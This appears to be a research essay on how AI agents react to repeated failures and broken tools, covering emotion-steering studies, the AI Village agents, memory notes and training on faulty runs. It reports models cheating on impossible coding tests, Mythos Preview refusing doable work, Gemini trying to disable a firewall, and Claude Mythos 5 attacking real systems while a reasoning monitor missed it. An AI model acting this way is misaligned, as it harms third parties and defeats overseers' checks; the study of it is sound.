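The newest models in these experiments, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old. In the contract experiment, models also had to answer without hidden reasoning, because they could otherwise have solved the task before estimating their chances. Newer agents may behave differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more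 incorrect answers. The questions didn't follow an earlier failure, so this result can't replace a new run of the contract experiment, but it shows that a model's willingness to try can change between versions for reasons unrelated to outages.

### Gemini's self-condemnation

In the summer of 2025, users shared transcripts in which Google's Gemini got stuck on a problem and condemned itself in increasingly extreme terms, sometimes repeating the same sentence many times. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called this an infinite-looping bug that the company was working to fix. A loop could explain the repetition, but not why Gemini repeated insults about itself. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) also cites a press report of Gemini deleting an entire project after an apparent crisis of self-worth.

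Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a similar case in an agent playing Pokémon. When the agent's creatures were low on health, it kept repeating in its reasoning that it needed to heal them or escape immediately. The report calls this simulated panic and says the agent's reasoning seemed to get worse at the same time. For stretches of the game, the agent stopped using its pathfinding tool, even though it still worked. But a difficult position in the game could have caused both the alarmed language and the poor play.

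In such episodes, the model may be imitating how people write when they fail, without the words affecting what it does. Or the words may reflect an internal state that also changes its actions. Watching an agent struggle can't show which is true, because repeated failure may cause despairing text and bad decisions independently. To find out, researchers need to change the suspected state while keeping the task the same.

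### Distress under repeated rejection

Soligo and colleagues found a reliable way to produce despairing language. They gave nine models a task and rejected every answer, usually with a neutral message asking the model to try again. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, and others were ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is. Another language model rated the frustration in 4,000 responses from each model on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 or more meant strong negative emotion and 10 meant incoherent breakdown.

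Over eight turns, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, contained strong negative emotion, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score for negative emotion rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth.

No answer could have satisfied the user, so these failures were uncontrollable, but Gemma still blamed itself. In one response it wrote that it was "clearly failing spectacularly". In another it asked why its brain was struggling, then answered "NO SOLUTION", which was correct because the number puzzles had no solution. In Abramson and colleagues' terms, Gemma gave a personal explanation for failing a task that anyone would have failed.

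Soligo and colleagues measured how the models expressed themselves, and mostly saw self-deprecation without a change in behavior. Exceptions included a Gemini Flash model that said it would no longer respond to messages saying only that it was wrong. The researchers didn't follow the rejections with a task the model could solve, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that condemned itself would have tried less.

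### Where the language comes from and how training removes it

To find the source of the language, Soligo and colleagues compared assistants with their base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. They gave each model the beginning of a response and let it continue. When the beginning was emotionally neutral, the Gemma assistant expressed strong frustration in 6% of continuations and its base model did so in 2%. The assistants from the Qwen and OLMo families never did.

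The base models had broadly similar tendencies to use despairing language, which fits the idea that they all learned it from human writing. Later training increased this language in Gemma and reduced it in the others. The absence of such language from a Qwen transcript may therefore reflect Qwen's training more than how Qwen would estimate its own ability.

Reassurance helped only partly. Telling Gemma that it was naturally calm, and that proving a puzzle impossible also counted as success, lowered its average score from 4.3 to 2 in three-turn conversations, but 10.5% of responses still showed strong negative emotion.

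Training Gemma with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to write the preferred response in each pair, worked much better. The researchers collected 280 pairs of responses to number puzzles, each with a frustrated response and a preferred calm one. After training, strongly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3% across all the evaluations, including those with ordinary questions. Training Gemma only to copy calm responses didn't work. Even after the preference training, 38% of the model's continuations were strongly frustrated when the researchers started it partway through an extreme outburst.

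Two checks suggest that such training weakened Gemma's internal emotional state rather than teaching the model to hide it. A language model processes text through a series of layers. The training worked nearly as well when it changed only layers 30 to 35, but it was ineffective when it changed only layer 40 onwards. If the training had just filtered the final wording, changing the later layers should have been enough. The researchers also estimated the emotional content of the model's middle layers and found much less after training, even when the model was processing text that expressed strong frustration.

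The training appears to have changed both Gemma's words and an internal state, but this result doesn't show that the state affected what Gemma did. The trained model kept its scores on standard tests of mathematics and reasoning. Those tests don't begin with a series of rejections, so they can't show whether the calmer Gemma would work better than the original after failing.

### Changing the state directly

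Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports a direct test of whether an internal state changes what a model does. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They then fed the stories back through the model and identified the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion.

They then gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, it had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that the lists used in the tests shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work for lists in general. The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt and grew stronger after each failure. It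 was strongest when the model considered cheating, and weakened once the shortcut had passed.

So far the researchers had only observed the state. They then artificially amplified the "desperate" pattern while the model worked on a range of similar tasks, and the model cheated more often. Amplifying the "calm" pattern made it cheat less. These results show that such states can affect what a model does, at least for this model and this kind of task.

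The model's wording was a poor guide to its internal state. Weakening "calm" made the model cheat more and write outbursts in capital letters. Amplifying "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning read as composed and methodical, so a monitor that searched for despairing language would have missed those cases.

The experiment shows that the pattern can cause cheating, but not how much of the cheating in an ordinary run comes from it, since the amplification was artificial. The pattern is also different from a low estimate of competence. It also became active when Claude noticed during a coding session that it was using up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process, and an agent can be short of time or space without doubting that it could do the job.

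Amplifying the "desperate" pattern made the model try something illegitimate, whereas a helpless agent would try less. These patterns also seem unlikely to carry a false lesson into later work, because Anthropic found that they mainly represent the emotion relevant to what the model is reading or writing at the moment, rather than a lasting mood. If an outage at 10:05 still affected an agent at 11:00 through such a pattern, it would most likely be because error messages or despairing remarks in the agent's context kept reactivating the pattern.

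*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* calls these states "functional emotions". *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes the name, arguing that the patterns change Claude's output without reorganising its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. This objection does not affect the steering results. Whether a model experiences anything in these states remains an open question.

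The two readings also overlap. According to Anthropic, a model learns representations of emotions to predict human writing, then uses them when it plays an assistant. The model could therefore be imitating a desperate person and also be in a state that makes it more likely to cheat. The evidence suggests that the imitation sometimes matters, but much of the despairing text that models write may still have little effect.

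### Repeated failure in the system cards

AI developers publish system cards to report how they tested a new model. Recent cards for Claude include evidence from ordinary use, where researchers observed the model's apparent emotions without changing them.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an automated tool to classify about 20,000 chat conversations and as many sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. Negative emotion appeared in 1.5% of the chats and 0.7% of the coding sessions. Task failure accounted for about 90% of the negative chats and all of the negative coding sessions. The chat failures included errors that users had to correct repeatedly, flawed documents and fabricated information. Most of these sound like Claude's own mistakes, so its self-criticism may often have been fair. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the welfare assessment of the next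 model.

Distress is also weak evidence that an environment is broken. Anthropic estimated that broken or impossible tasks caused only around 1% of the distress during Mythos 5.1's training. The rest came from tasks that were hard or whose answers were hard to check. Responses where the model kept changing its answer were three to five times more likely to include distress, which suggests that distress often accompanies uncertainty. Even so, Anthropic sometimes used signs of distress to find badly framed tasks when training an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

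The clearest example of a broken tool comes from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. The model needed a command-line tool to answer a simple question, but the tool never returned any output. The model made 847 attempts, which included trying to get results out through filenames, network ports and DNS lookups. The "frustrated" pattern peaked during the early failures, while "desperate" built up gradually. The model labelled one workaround a "Desperate hack" and later drafted and redrafted an apology.

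Nobody intervened on these patterns, so the run doesn't establish that they caused the workarounds, but it shows that an agent can use despairing language while putting in enormous effort. In another run, Mythos Preview was asked to prove something that couldn't be proved. It said it was giving up but kept working, and eventually presented an incorrect proof with confidence.

By contrast, several people using Mythos Preview inside Anthropic reported that it decided a task was too difficult, didn't wish to continue, and kept refusing even after several further exchanges. Anthropic's monitoring for negative emotion didn't detect these cases, but people reported them often enough that the company thought they might be more than isolated incidents. These refusals look more like helplessness than the 847 attempts do. But Anthropic lists them separately from task failure and doesn't connect them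 to earlier failures that the agent could not have prevented.

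## Blaming the environment and writing the blame into memory

Gemma blamed itself for failing puzzles that had no solution. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and take its own errors as evidence that its environment is broken or hostile. The agent that sent an impossible date range at 10:45 did this when it noted that search was still down.

During a real outage, an agent is right to blame the outage for its failed searches rather than itself. Doing so keeps the agent from lowering its estimate of its own ability, so it has no reason to avoid searching once the service returns. But blaming an outage can also become an excuse when the real cause is the agent's own malformed query. Each time the agent repeats the query, it gets another error that looks like further evidence of an outage.

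### Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village

A well-documented case comes from the AI Village, a project in which the research group AI Digest gives agents open-ended goals and lets the public watch. As Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*, most agents operate their own Linux computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click and what to type. They share a group chat, and each has a persistent memory. After about 40 actions, an agent writes down what it wants to remember and starts a new session with that note added to its earlier ones. When the notes get too long, the agent condenses them. The memory carries over from one goal to the next.

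In the summer of 2025, the agents competed to sell merchandise online. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an account of the contest, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, and listed the faults it believed it had encountered, including a password manager that blocked a signup form, a "Publish" button that did nothing, and a broken terminal. The project's editors added notes saying that most of these were Gemini's own mistakes, such as misclicking or filling in a form incorrectly, but they acknowledged one real problem in the software connecting Gemini to its terminal. Gemini was therefore partly right, and the real fault may have made the imagined ones more plausible.

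On 9 July, Gemini published a plea for help, which is reproduced in *Why we need a machine sociology #5* (Carrigan, 2026). In it, Gemini blamed "a fundamentally broken environment" and described itself as completely isolated, although it had earlier emailed the project's help desk and ignored the reply. The next day, staff found that Gemini was clicking on the wrong things because it was misusing the tool that finds a button's position on the screen. They restarted the computer, and Gemini went back to work.

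Gemini's memory probably helped sustain the belief. Tekofsky points out in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Gemini had logged repeated interface errors in its memory, which led it to expect the next misclick to be a system bug too.

That September, the agents were supposed to spend a week debating each other. The project's director, Adam Binksmith, told them that almost all the bugs they had reported had been misclicks or misunderstandings, and that they should have "a very strong prior on operator error". They spent the last two days documenting bugs anyway. According to AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges*, the agents couldn't reproduce 48% of the bugs they tested. The other 52% weren't necessarily real, because an agent that makes the same mistake twice will also reproduce its bug. (Claude models write AI Digest's summaries of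 the Village, which carry a warning about possible inaccuracies.)

In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz report that Gemini once led the other agents in a week of debugging, and together the agents documented 26 bugs. Gemini also gave its problems names, such as "the Paperclip-Labyrinth", and wrote of "systemic hostility".

On 9 December 2025, day 252 of the project, Binksmith corrected the agents again, telling them that unexpected behaviour nearly always came from their own wrong inputs and that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were particularly prone to misreading their mistakes. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) quotes Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply that the failures were probably its own errors and that documenting them was a waste of time. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the episode "The Great Misinterpretation" in its memory.

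Gemini 3 Pro, which had kept similar records, asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs. The volunteer could not reproduce them. Gemini 3 Pro then recorded in its memory that it had debunked the bugs through its own testing, without mentioning Binksmith. The new note was right that the bugs were not real but wrong about how the agent had learned this. A later session that read the note would have no reason to take Binksmith's next correction more seriously.

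Gemini 2.5 Pro's change of mind didn't last. In May 2026, it reported a "Filesystem Write Revocation attack". AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) describes this as almost certainly an ordinary disk problem. Gemini then wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about an intelligent adversary working through its computer. The December correction may have disappeared from its memory during a rewrite, or it may have stayed there without affecting what Gemini did.

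### The nine-minute intervention

AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describes what happened after the project's staff asked all the other agents to help Gemini on 22 June 2026. Gemini believed that someone was blocking its network, so it searched the web for a program that could take down the firewall. The search worked, which was evidence that nobody was blocking the network, but Gemini concluded that the adversary was filtering its searches by keyword and that a specific enough query could get through.

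The other agents urged Gemini not to touch the firewall and suggested two harmless tests, fetching a web page from the command line and simulating a program installation. Another agent pointed out that the blocked connections Gemini had found were normal firewall behaviour. Both tests succeeded, and Gemini formally retracted its theory.

AI Village's *Saving Gemini* gives the recovery time as nine minutes. In AI Digest's log, the retraction comes about an hour after the staff's 16:00 request, so the nine minutes probably cover only part of the exchange. By the end of the day, Gemini had written the full correction into its memory, and the correction was still there a week later.

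Once Gemini gave up the false belief that had diverted its effort, it accepted its assigned goals and worked on them again, but it was no better at achieving them. Most of its failures came from misclicks and odd ideas about how to solve technical problems, which the intervention hadn't changed. Gemini also kept finding faults outside itself, although it now called them bugs instead of attacks.

Gemini reported that a website's search and filters were "completely broken", then conceded that its tests were flawed. According to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, this retraction had not lasted by November 2026. Some of Gemini's trouble with the browser and with entering text was real, but it tended to blame the tool before checking.

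These observations come from one project, not a controlled experiment. The Village runs a single copy of most models, each with one accumulated memory, and Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same pattern or whether it came from this copy's history. The case shows that an agent can blame its environment for months, but not how common this is or how much the memory and the model each contributed.

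### When other agents believe it

Kozobarich and Horwitz claim that Gemini's beliefs changed what other agents did. In their account, the usually stable Claude agents heard so much confident technical talk about bugs that they stopped trusting their own observations. They came to believe that the platform was broken, so they stopped attempting tasks they were capable of doing. Kozobarich and Horwitz call this a form of learned helplessness.

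If the account is right, the effect resembles universal helplessness, the belief that no agent could succeed in this environment. But it doesn't meet the first criterion for learned helplessness, because the Claude agents hadn't necessarily met failures that no action could change. They had heard about failures from another agent. This is closer to a developer telling them that the tools are unreliable, except that the other agent's warning was mostly false.

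The evidence is also thin. Kozobarich and Horwitz are enthusiasts unaffiliated with the project who describe their article as far from rigorous. They don't count how often agents stopped or compare agents that had heard Gemini's claims with agents that hadn't. Tekofsky, who works on the project, confirms that Gemini's claims led other agents to doubt their own computers, but doesn't say that those agents gave up on tasks as a result.

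Other false beliefs have certainly spread through the Village. OpenAI's o3 once invented a list of 93 contacts for an event, and every agent came to believe the list was real and they lost more than eight hours as a result. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, describes an experiment outside the Village in which researchers exposed agents to group discussions where other agents gave persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts. The agents later adopted the false claims as memories.

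A group of agents can also blame one of its members for a real technical fault. During a game in the Village, a technical failure affected one agent, and the others voted it out as a suspected saboteur. The next day, a staff member explained that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one of them recorded in memory that the agent they had voted out had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Anyone who relied on that note would distrust the agent the next time its tools broke.

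Kozobarich gives one example that looks more like ordinary helplessness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was struggling through short sessions with technical faults. It kept promising to make progress, then quit 80 minutes early, and only repeated automatic reminders got it working again. These failures did come partly from the environment. But the agent may have quit because it expected to fail, or because it had run out of ideas while the faults persisted.

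Agents don't always adopt a confident colleague's theory. In June 2026, several agents told Gemini almost at once that there was no adversary. But the staff had already told them that Gemini was struggling and asked them to stay true to what they thought was real, so this wasn't a fair test of whether they would have resisted the theory unprompted. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the Village's agents, wrote in *DeepSeek News Wire* in early 2026 that the bugs agents reported were still almost always their own errors, but that the Village had become better at telling these errors from real bugs.

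### How a passing fault becomes a standing belief

Suppose a search service starts failing at 14:02. An agent tries it several times and gets its last error at 14:40. Its session is ending, so it writes the note "search is broken". The note is accurate at the time, but the service recovers at 14:45.

The next session starts at 14:50. The errors are no longer in the agent's context, and the note appears alongside permanent facts, such as the agent's name and tools. The note has no date, so the agent can't tell whether it is ten minutes old or three months old. It treats the note as fact and avoids searching, so it never makes the call that would prove the note wrong. When the memory gets too long, the agent may shorten the note further or merge it with others into something like "the platform's tools are unreliable", which also covers tools that never failed.

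This is a more durable form of the hot stove effect. An agent can reread the errors that led it to rate a tool poorly if they are still in its context, but if it has only the note, it can't check how many errors there were or whether a malformed query caused them.

Agents in the Village have described the same loss. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle." Kozobarich adds that agents often catch such mistakes within a session by checking their action logs, but after enough summaries only the conclusion is left.

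A note can also drift further from the evidence each time an agent reuses it. During a project to reduce poverty, the agents built a website and received a polite, probably automated rejection of it from the charity Heifer International. They recorded this in memory as proof that the website was useful. By the end of the project, they were telling people that the charity was using the website to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

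Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory contained a plausible example in November 2026. It recorded that a "critical GUI failure" in an early task (a failure of the graphical interface of windows and buttons) had forced Gemini to develop a workflow using only the command line. The interface may have failed, and the workflow may have suited Gemini because it often misclicked. But the passage included no date, symptom or suggestion to try the interface again.

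A better note about the search service would be "search returned error 503 from 14:02 to 14:40; retest". The error code gives a later session some evidence about the cause. The times of the first and last errors show how old the evidence is without implying that the agent knows when the outage ended. The note also covers only one service and includes a reminder to retest, which is the action most likely to correct the note if it is wrong.

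The same habit would help with misclicks. If Gemini had recorded where it clicked when the "Publish" button did nothing, a later session could have found that the click had missed the button. A note saying only that the button was broken doesn't give the next session a click location to check.

An agent may fail to follow even a good note. Claude Opus 4.7 sent a duplicate message in the Village although its memory contained a rule meant to prevent this. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves" and that it needed to turn them into steps it would take at fixed points. GPT-5.5 wrote a script that blocked duplicate messages. By the same reasoning, having the harness run a test search at the start of each session is more reliable than leaving the agent a note to retest.

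### Experiments on wrong lessons

Researchers have measured the harm that wrong notes do, but mostly using lessons about how to complete a task rather than notes about outages. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that an agent can copy an error from a stored record, store the result, and so pass the error on to later tasks. When the researchers added errors to the starting memory of AgentDriver, a driving agent, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs.

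Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, found 355 failures across five memory systems on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. They used a language model to compare each failed run with a successful one, and it attributed 52% of the failures to something in memory that the agent had followed. In 20% of the failures, the lesson was wrong. In others, the agent applied a valid lesson to the wrong situation, misused it, or overlooked a better one. The remaining 48% had no visible link to memory, which is unsurprising because agents also fail by chance on tasks they usually solve.

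In one example, an agent had a stored rule that a household task ended once an object was next to a lit lamp. The run that the rule came from contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule, so it stopped too soon.

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to record each lesson's provenance, or where it came from. Their system, WikiTrace, links every lesson to a summary and the full record of the original run. The agent can open these files whenever it chooses, and is instructed to do so when a lesson is vague, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, or when an action fails. A comparison agent received the same lessons without the links or these instructions.

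| | Average score | Failures on tasks usually solved without memory |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to their sources | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The 9.7% comes from running the agent again without memory, so it measures ordinary variation between runs. Lessons that were wrong or out of place caused 13 failures with the links and 26 without them.

Lee and colleagues credit access to the original runs for the improvement, but some of the benefit may come from an instruction to be sceptical. Only the agent with links to those runs was told when to doubt a lesson, and it did better than the comparison agent even in runs where it never opened a source.

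Linking a note to the run it came from is better at exposing a wrong inference than an outdated one. If an agent followed the link from "search is broken" to the original run, it would find real 503 errors and might trust the note more. The link would help only if the agent also checked the date.

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested a more radical remedy, storing what happened and discarding the conclusions. They were concerned that a bad rule might come back after being deleted. An agent that follows the rule leaves records of its actions, and when it later draws lessons from those records, it may arrive at the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. In the case of the search service, an agent that believes search is broken produces repeated runs without searching, and in a later session it could easily conclude from these runs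 that the job is best done without search.

The Anti-Persistence system keeps the full record and outcome of every task. For each new task, it retrieves similar records and may draw advice from them, but it discards that advice afterwards. The table shows success rates on new tasks, averaged over three benchmarks and three models.

| What the agent keeps between tasks | Average success rate |
|---|---|
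| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules and summaries | 49.0% |
| Records, rules and summaries | 49.3% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary advice for each task | 59.9% |

Adding stored rules to the records lowered the average by about 4 points, although it helped one of the three models. Rules can also be worse than no memory. With Llama-4-Scout on a set of household tasks, ExpeL, an established method that stores rules, succeeded 7.2% of the time, compared with 29.3% for an agent without memory. The evidence for error reproduction is weaker. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules that fit the idea but don't prove it. Their own system could still reproduce errors, since bad advice can influence the records that the agent keeps.

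Repeated rewriting is a separate source of damage to an agent's memory. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents could get worse as they gained experience, in one case on the same problems they had built their memory from. Each rewrite built on earlier ones, so small errors accumulated. Preventing the agent from rewriting old notes improved its score by 6.8 points over the original method. Doing this and also hiding the old notes while it wrote new ones improved the score by 26.8 points over the original method, which suggests that old conclusions were distorting what the agent learned from new evidence. An agent in the Village sees its old notes whenever it writes a new one.

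An expiry time on each note would deal more directly with outages. If "search is broken" expired after an hour, the agent would try the service again, and would make one failed call if it was still down. The right period depends on the fault. A note about a 503 error should perhaps expire within the hour, while a note that a service has renamed a field may stay accurate for months.

Wang and colleagues use a gradual form of expiry when their system decides how to use its records. The system multiplies the weight of an earlier result by a factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for each step of age. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a result 20 steps older than the latest one would count for about 12% as much. They discount only the results about which kind of advice worked, not the records themselves, so their experiment doesn't show whether ageing would protect an agent from an outdated note about a tool.

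### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

An agent can also wrongly decide that its surroundings aren't real. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. As with Gemini's terminal, the false belief had some basis, because the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access.

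The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence against this. Anthropic showed the same tool outputs, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model that hadn't seen the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly but tended to misread it during the task.

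Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified what it was doing. Anthropic had earlier reported that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, but later regretted making such strong claims based on what Claude had said. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the incident with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning also accepted the false claim that the environment was simulated, and would have missed the incident.

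Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave, addresses this kind of reasoning. It says that Claude may meet obstacles in long tasks, such as failed tests, denied permissions and confirmation steps that cause delay. Claude should avoid motivated reasoning towards conclusions that would let it finish some version of the task, and should be especially careful about deciding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard doesn't apply. It should consider what would be at stake if the situation were real, and it may report that it can't see a way to do the task as specified.

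This guidance mainly concerns excuses for going ahead, but an agent can also blame the environment as an excuse for stopping. In a Village chess tournament, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported "game-breaking bugs" to the help desk, and it quit after staff suggested that it do its best with workarounds. An agent in that position may sincerely report that it can't do the task and still be wrong, because it hasn't checked whether it caused the problem itself.

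## Habits trained in by broken or hostile environments

An agent can rewrite a false note in its memory, as Gemini eventually did, but it can't rewrite its model's weights. A habit in the weights affects every session of every agent that runs on the model, and nothing in the agent's context shows where the habit came from.

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a grader, usually a program that runs tests, gives the attempt a score called the reward. Training software then adjusts the model's weights to make choices that preceded high rewards more likely and choices that preceded low rewards less likely. The model's resulting way of choosing actions is called its policy. If runs that use a tool score badly, the model will use the tool less, even if an outage was the only reason for the low scores.

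### When avoiding a good tool earns more reward

Suppose an agent can answer questions by searching or from what the model already knows. It succeeds 80% of the time when it searches and the search tool is up, and 50% of the time without searching. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. If search is down in a fraction $q$ of training runs, and every run that relies on it then scores zero, searching earns less than not searching when

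$$0.8\,(1-q) < 0.5, \quad\text{that is, when } q > 0.375.$$

Suppose a model succeeds 50% of the time when it answers from memory and 80% of the time when it uses a working search tool, but always fails if it searches during an outage. If outages affect 20% of training runs, searching is still better, with a 64% success rate. If they affect half of the runs, searching succeeds only 40% of the time, and training will push the model towards answering from memory. That policy is right for the training environment but wrong when a developer deploys the model with a search tool that almost always works, because the agent will succeed half the time when it could succeed about 80% of the time.

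More generally, if the success rate is $a$ with a working tool and $b$ without it, the agent does better by avoiding the tool when the outage rate exceeds $1 - b/a$. A tool that raises success only from 50% to 55% loses its advantage once the outage rate passes about 9%. Habits with small benefits, such as checking a second source, are therefore easier to train away than habits the agent can't do without.

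This arithmetic assumes that an outage makes the run fail. If the agent can see the error and fall back on what it knows, its success rate when it tries search first is $0.8(1-q) + 0.5q$, which is above 50% unless search is always down. So a fault that ends the run, or one that the agent hasn't learned to recover from, is more likely to teach it to avoid search than a readable error message is.

Outages that hit every kind of run equally multiply the expected reward of each option by the same factor, so the best option stays the best and training doesn't favour avoidance. They add noise, because a good choice sometimes scores zero by chance, so the model needs more runs to learn the same thing. Faults bias the policy only when they affect some choices more than others.

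Faulty environments can discourage agents from working for longer, as well as from using tools. Suppose each step has a 0.5% chance of hitting a fault that ends the run. A careful approach that takes 100 steps and would otherwise succeed 80% of the time now succeeds 48% of the time. The success rate of a hasty approach that takes 10 steps drops only from 55% to 52%. Training on these runs would favour the hasty approach, even though no individual tool is especially unreliable.

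Avoiding a tool during training also keeps the model from getting evidence that could correct the habit, just as it does within a session. If the model has learned to search in only 2% of its runs, a batch of eight attempts at a task has about a 15% chance of including a search.

### Two timeouts among eight runs

Many developers use a method called group-relative policy optimization, in which the model attempts the same task several times and the training software compares the attempts with each other. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, give the formula for run $i$ with reward $r_i$:

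$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The result is the run's advantage. A positive advantage makes the choices in that run more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If $k$ of $n$ runs succeed, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(n-k)/k}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{k/(n-k)}$.

Suppose the model takes the same good action in all eight runs, but timeouts end two of them. Those two runs get an advantage of about −1.73 each, and the other six get +0.58. Without the timeouts, all eight would have succeeded, every advantage would have been zero, and the weights would not have changed.

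The good action stays roughly as likely as before, because six small increases in its probability offset two large decreases. The update instead affects whatever else differed between the runs. If the two unlucky runs happened to include an extra check, the model becomes a little less likely to check. Over many tasks these accidents should average out, unless checking itself makes timeouts more likely.

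The result is worse when the runs take different approaches. Suppose four runs search and would all succeed without timeouts, while four answer from memory and two of those succeed. The table shows what happens when timeouts end three of the searches.

| Treatment of the three timeouts | Average advantage of searching | Average advantage of answering from memory |
|---|---|---|
| No timeouts occur | +0.58 | −0.58 |
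| Count them as failures | −0.26 | +0.26 |
| Drop them before comparing runs | +0.82 | −0.20 |

Counting the timeouts as failures reverses the lesson. Dropping them restores it, although only one search is left to learn from.

False failures affect training most on tasks that the model has mastered. Pu and colleagues used groups of 32 runs, and late in training the model usually succeeded on every run in a group. If a server fault makes one of those runs look like a failure, that run gets an advantage of −5.57 and the others get +0.18. Without the fault, every advantage would be zero and the task would not change the model's weights.

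### How developers keep faults out of training

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how training of the previous version of KAT-Coder, a coding model, often crashed or improved slowly. Its developers misdiagnosed the problem and put considerable effort into adjusting the learning algorithm. An audit of early runs then found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated computer in which the agent works.

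Overfull disks caused timeouts that spoiled 6% to 7% of runs. Separate software bugs corrupted the grader's verdict on another 6% to 7%, effectively flipping the reward. In the worst cases, a single sandbox error left the agent with blank output for about 40 steps, whatever it typed, and made the reward for the whole run unreliable.

The engineers repaired the sandbox, which brought the overall error rate below 2%, and training then collapsed about a tenth as often. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes to the training may also have reduced the collapses.

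Repairs can't prevent every fault, so developers also remove affected runs from training. Pu and colleagues trained a model on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. If the agent wrote an infinite loop or used up its own memory, the run scored zero. If the server crashed, or killed the run because a neighbouring run had taken too much memory, the researchers dropped the run before calculating advantages.

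The software needs to drop faulty runs before it calculates advantages. Otherwise, the false failures lower the average and make the remaining runs look better than they were. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes joint training on office, software and command-line tasks, gives the same reason for excluding infrastructure failures from both the comparison and the update. *ClawGym II* (2026) also excludes runs with explicit sandbox failures from both.

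*iCoder-27B* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training process that an AI agent largely directed, within rules set by people. The agent concluded that the model was learning from infrastructure failures as if they were its own. In one case, the test program tried to open a missing file before it reached the model's answer. The agent drew up a fixed list of system faults. Runs that hit one were retried, and any that still had no verdict were marked −1 so that the software would leave them out.

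Yang, Lyu and colleagues point out that giving the faulty runs the group's average reward exaggerates every other run's advantage. Although an average score is neither good nor bad, adding it makes the group look less varied than it is. With three successes, three failures and two faults, the valid runs should get advantages of +1 and −1, but filling in the average for the faulty runs changes these to about +1.15 and −1.15.

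Pu and colleagues reported the largest gain. Training levelled off at about 47% of tasks solved before they stabilized the AppWorld server, and comparable training reached 73% to 74% afterwards. They had also isolated runs from each other and begun restarting unhealthy servers, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from dropping false failures. They also didn't record how many runs they dropped. The gains in scores and stability in this work and the KAT-Coder report are consistent with the arithmetic above, but they don't establish that either model had learned to avoid a tool.

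Such avoidance would be hard to trace to outages, because training can damage tool use in other ways. *Maco-RL* reports that when the model was updated on one type of task at a time, its reward on office tasks fell to zero by step 25 and its tool use broke down. Combining all the task types in every update prevented this. *Maco-RL* suggests that updates on the other tasks may have changed how the model used tools.

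### What dropping faulty runs can miss

Some faults look like agent errors and so stay in the training data. *ClawGym II* describes a parser that occasionally cut off tool calls the model had written correctly. No server had crashed, so a filter for sandbox failures would have missed the fault. The fix was to wait for the model's complete output before parsing.

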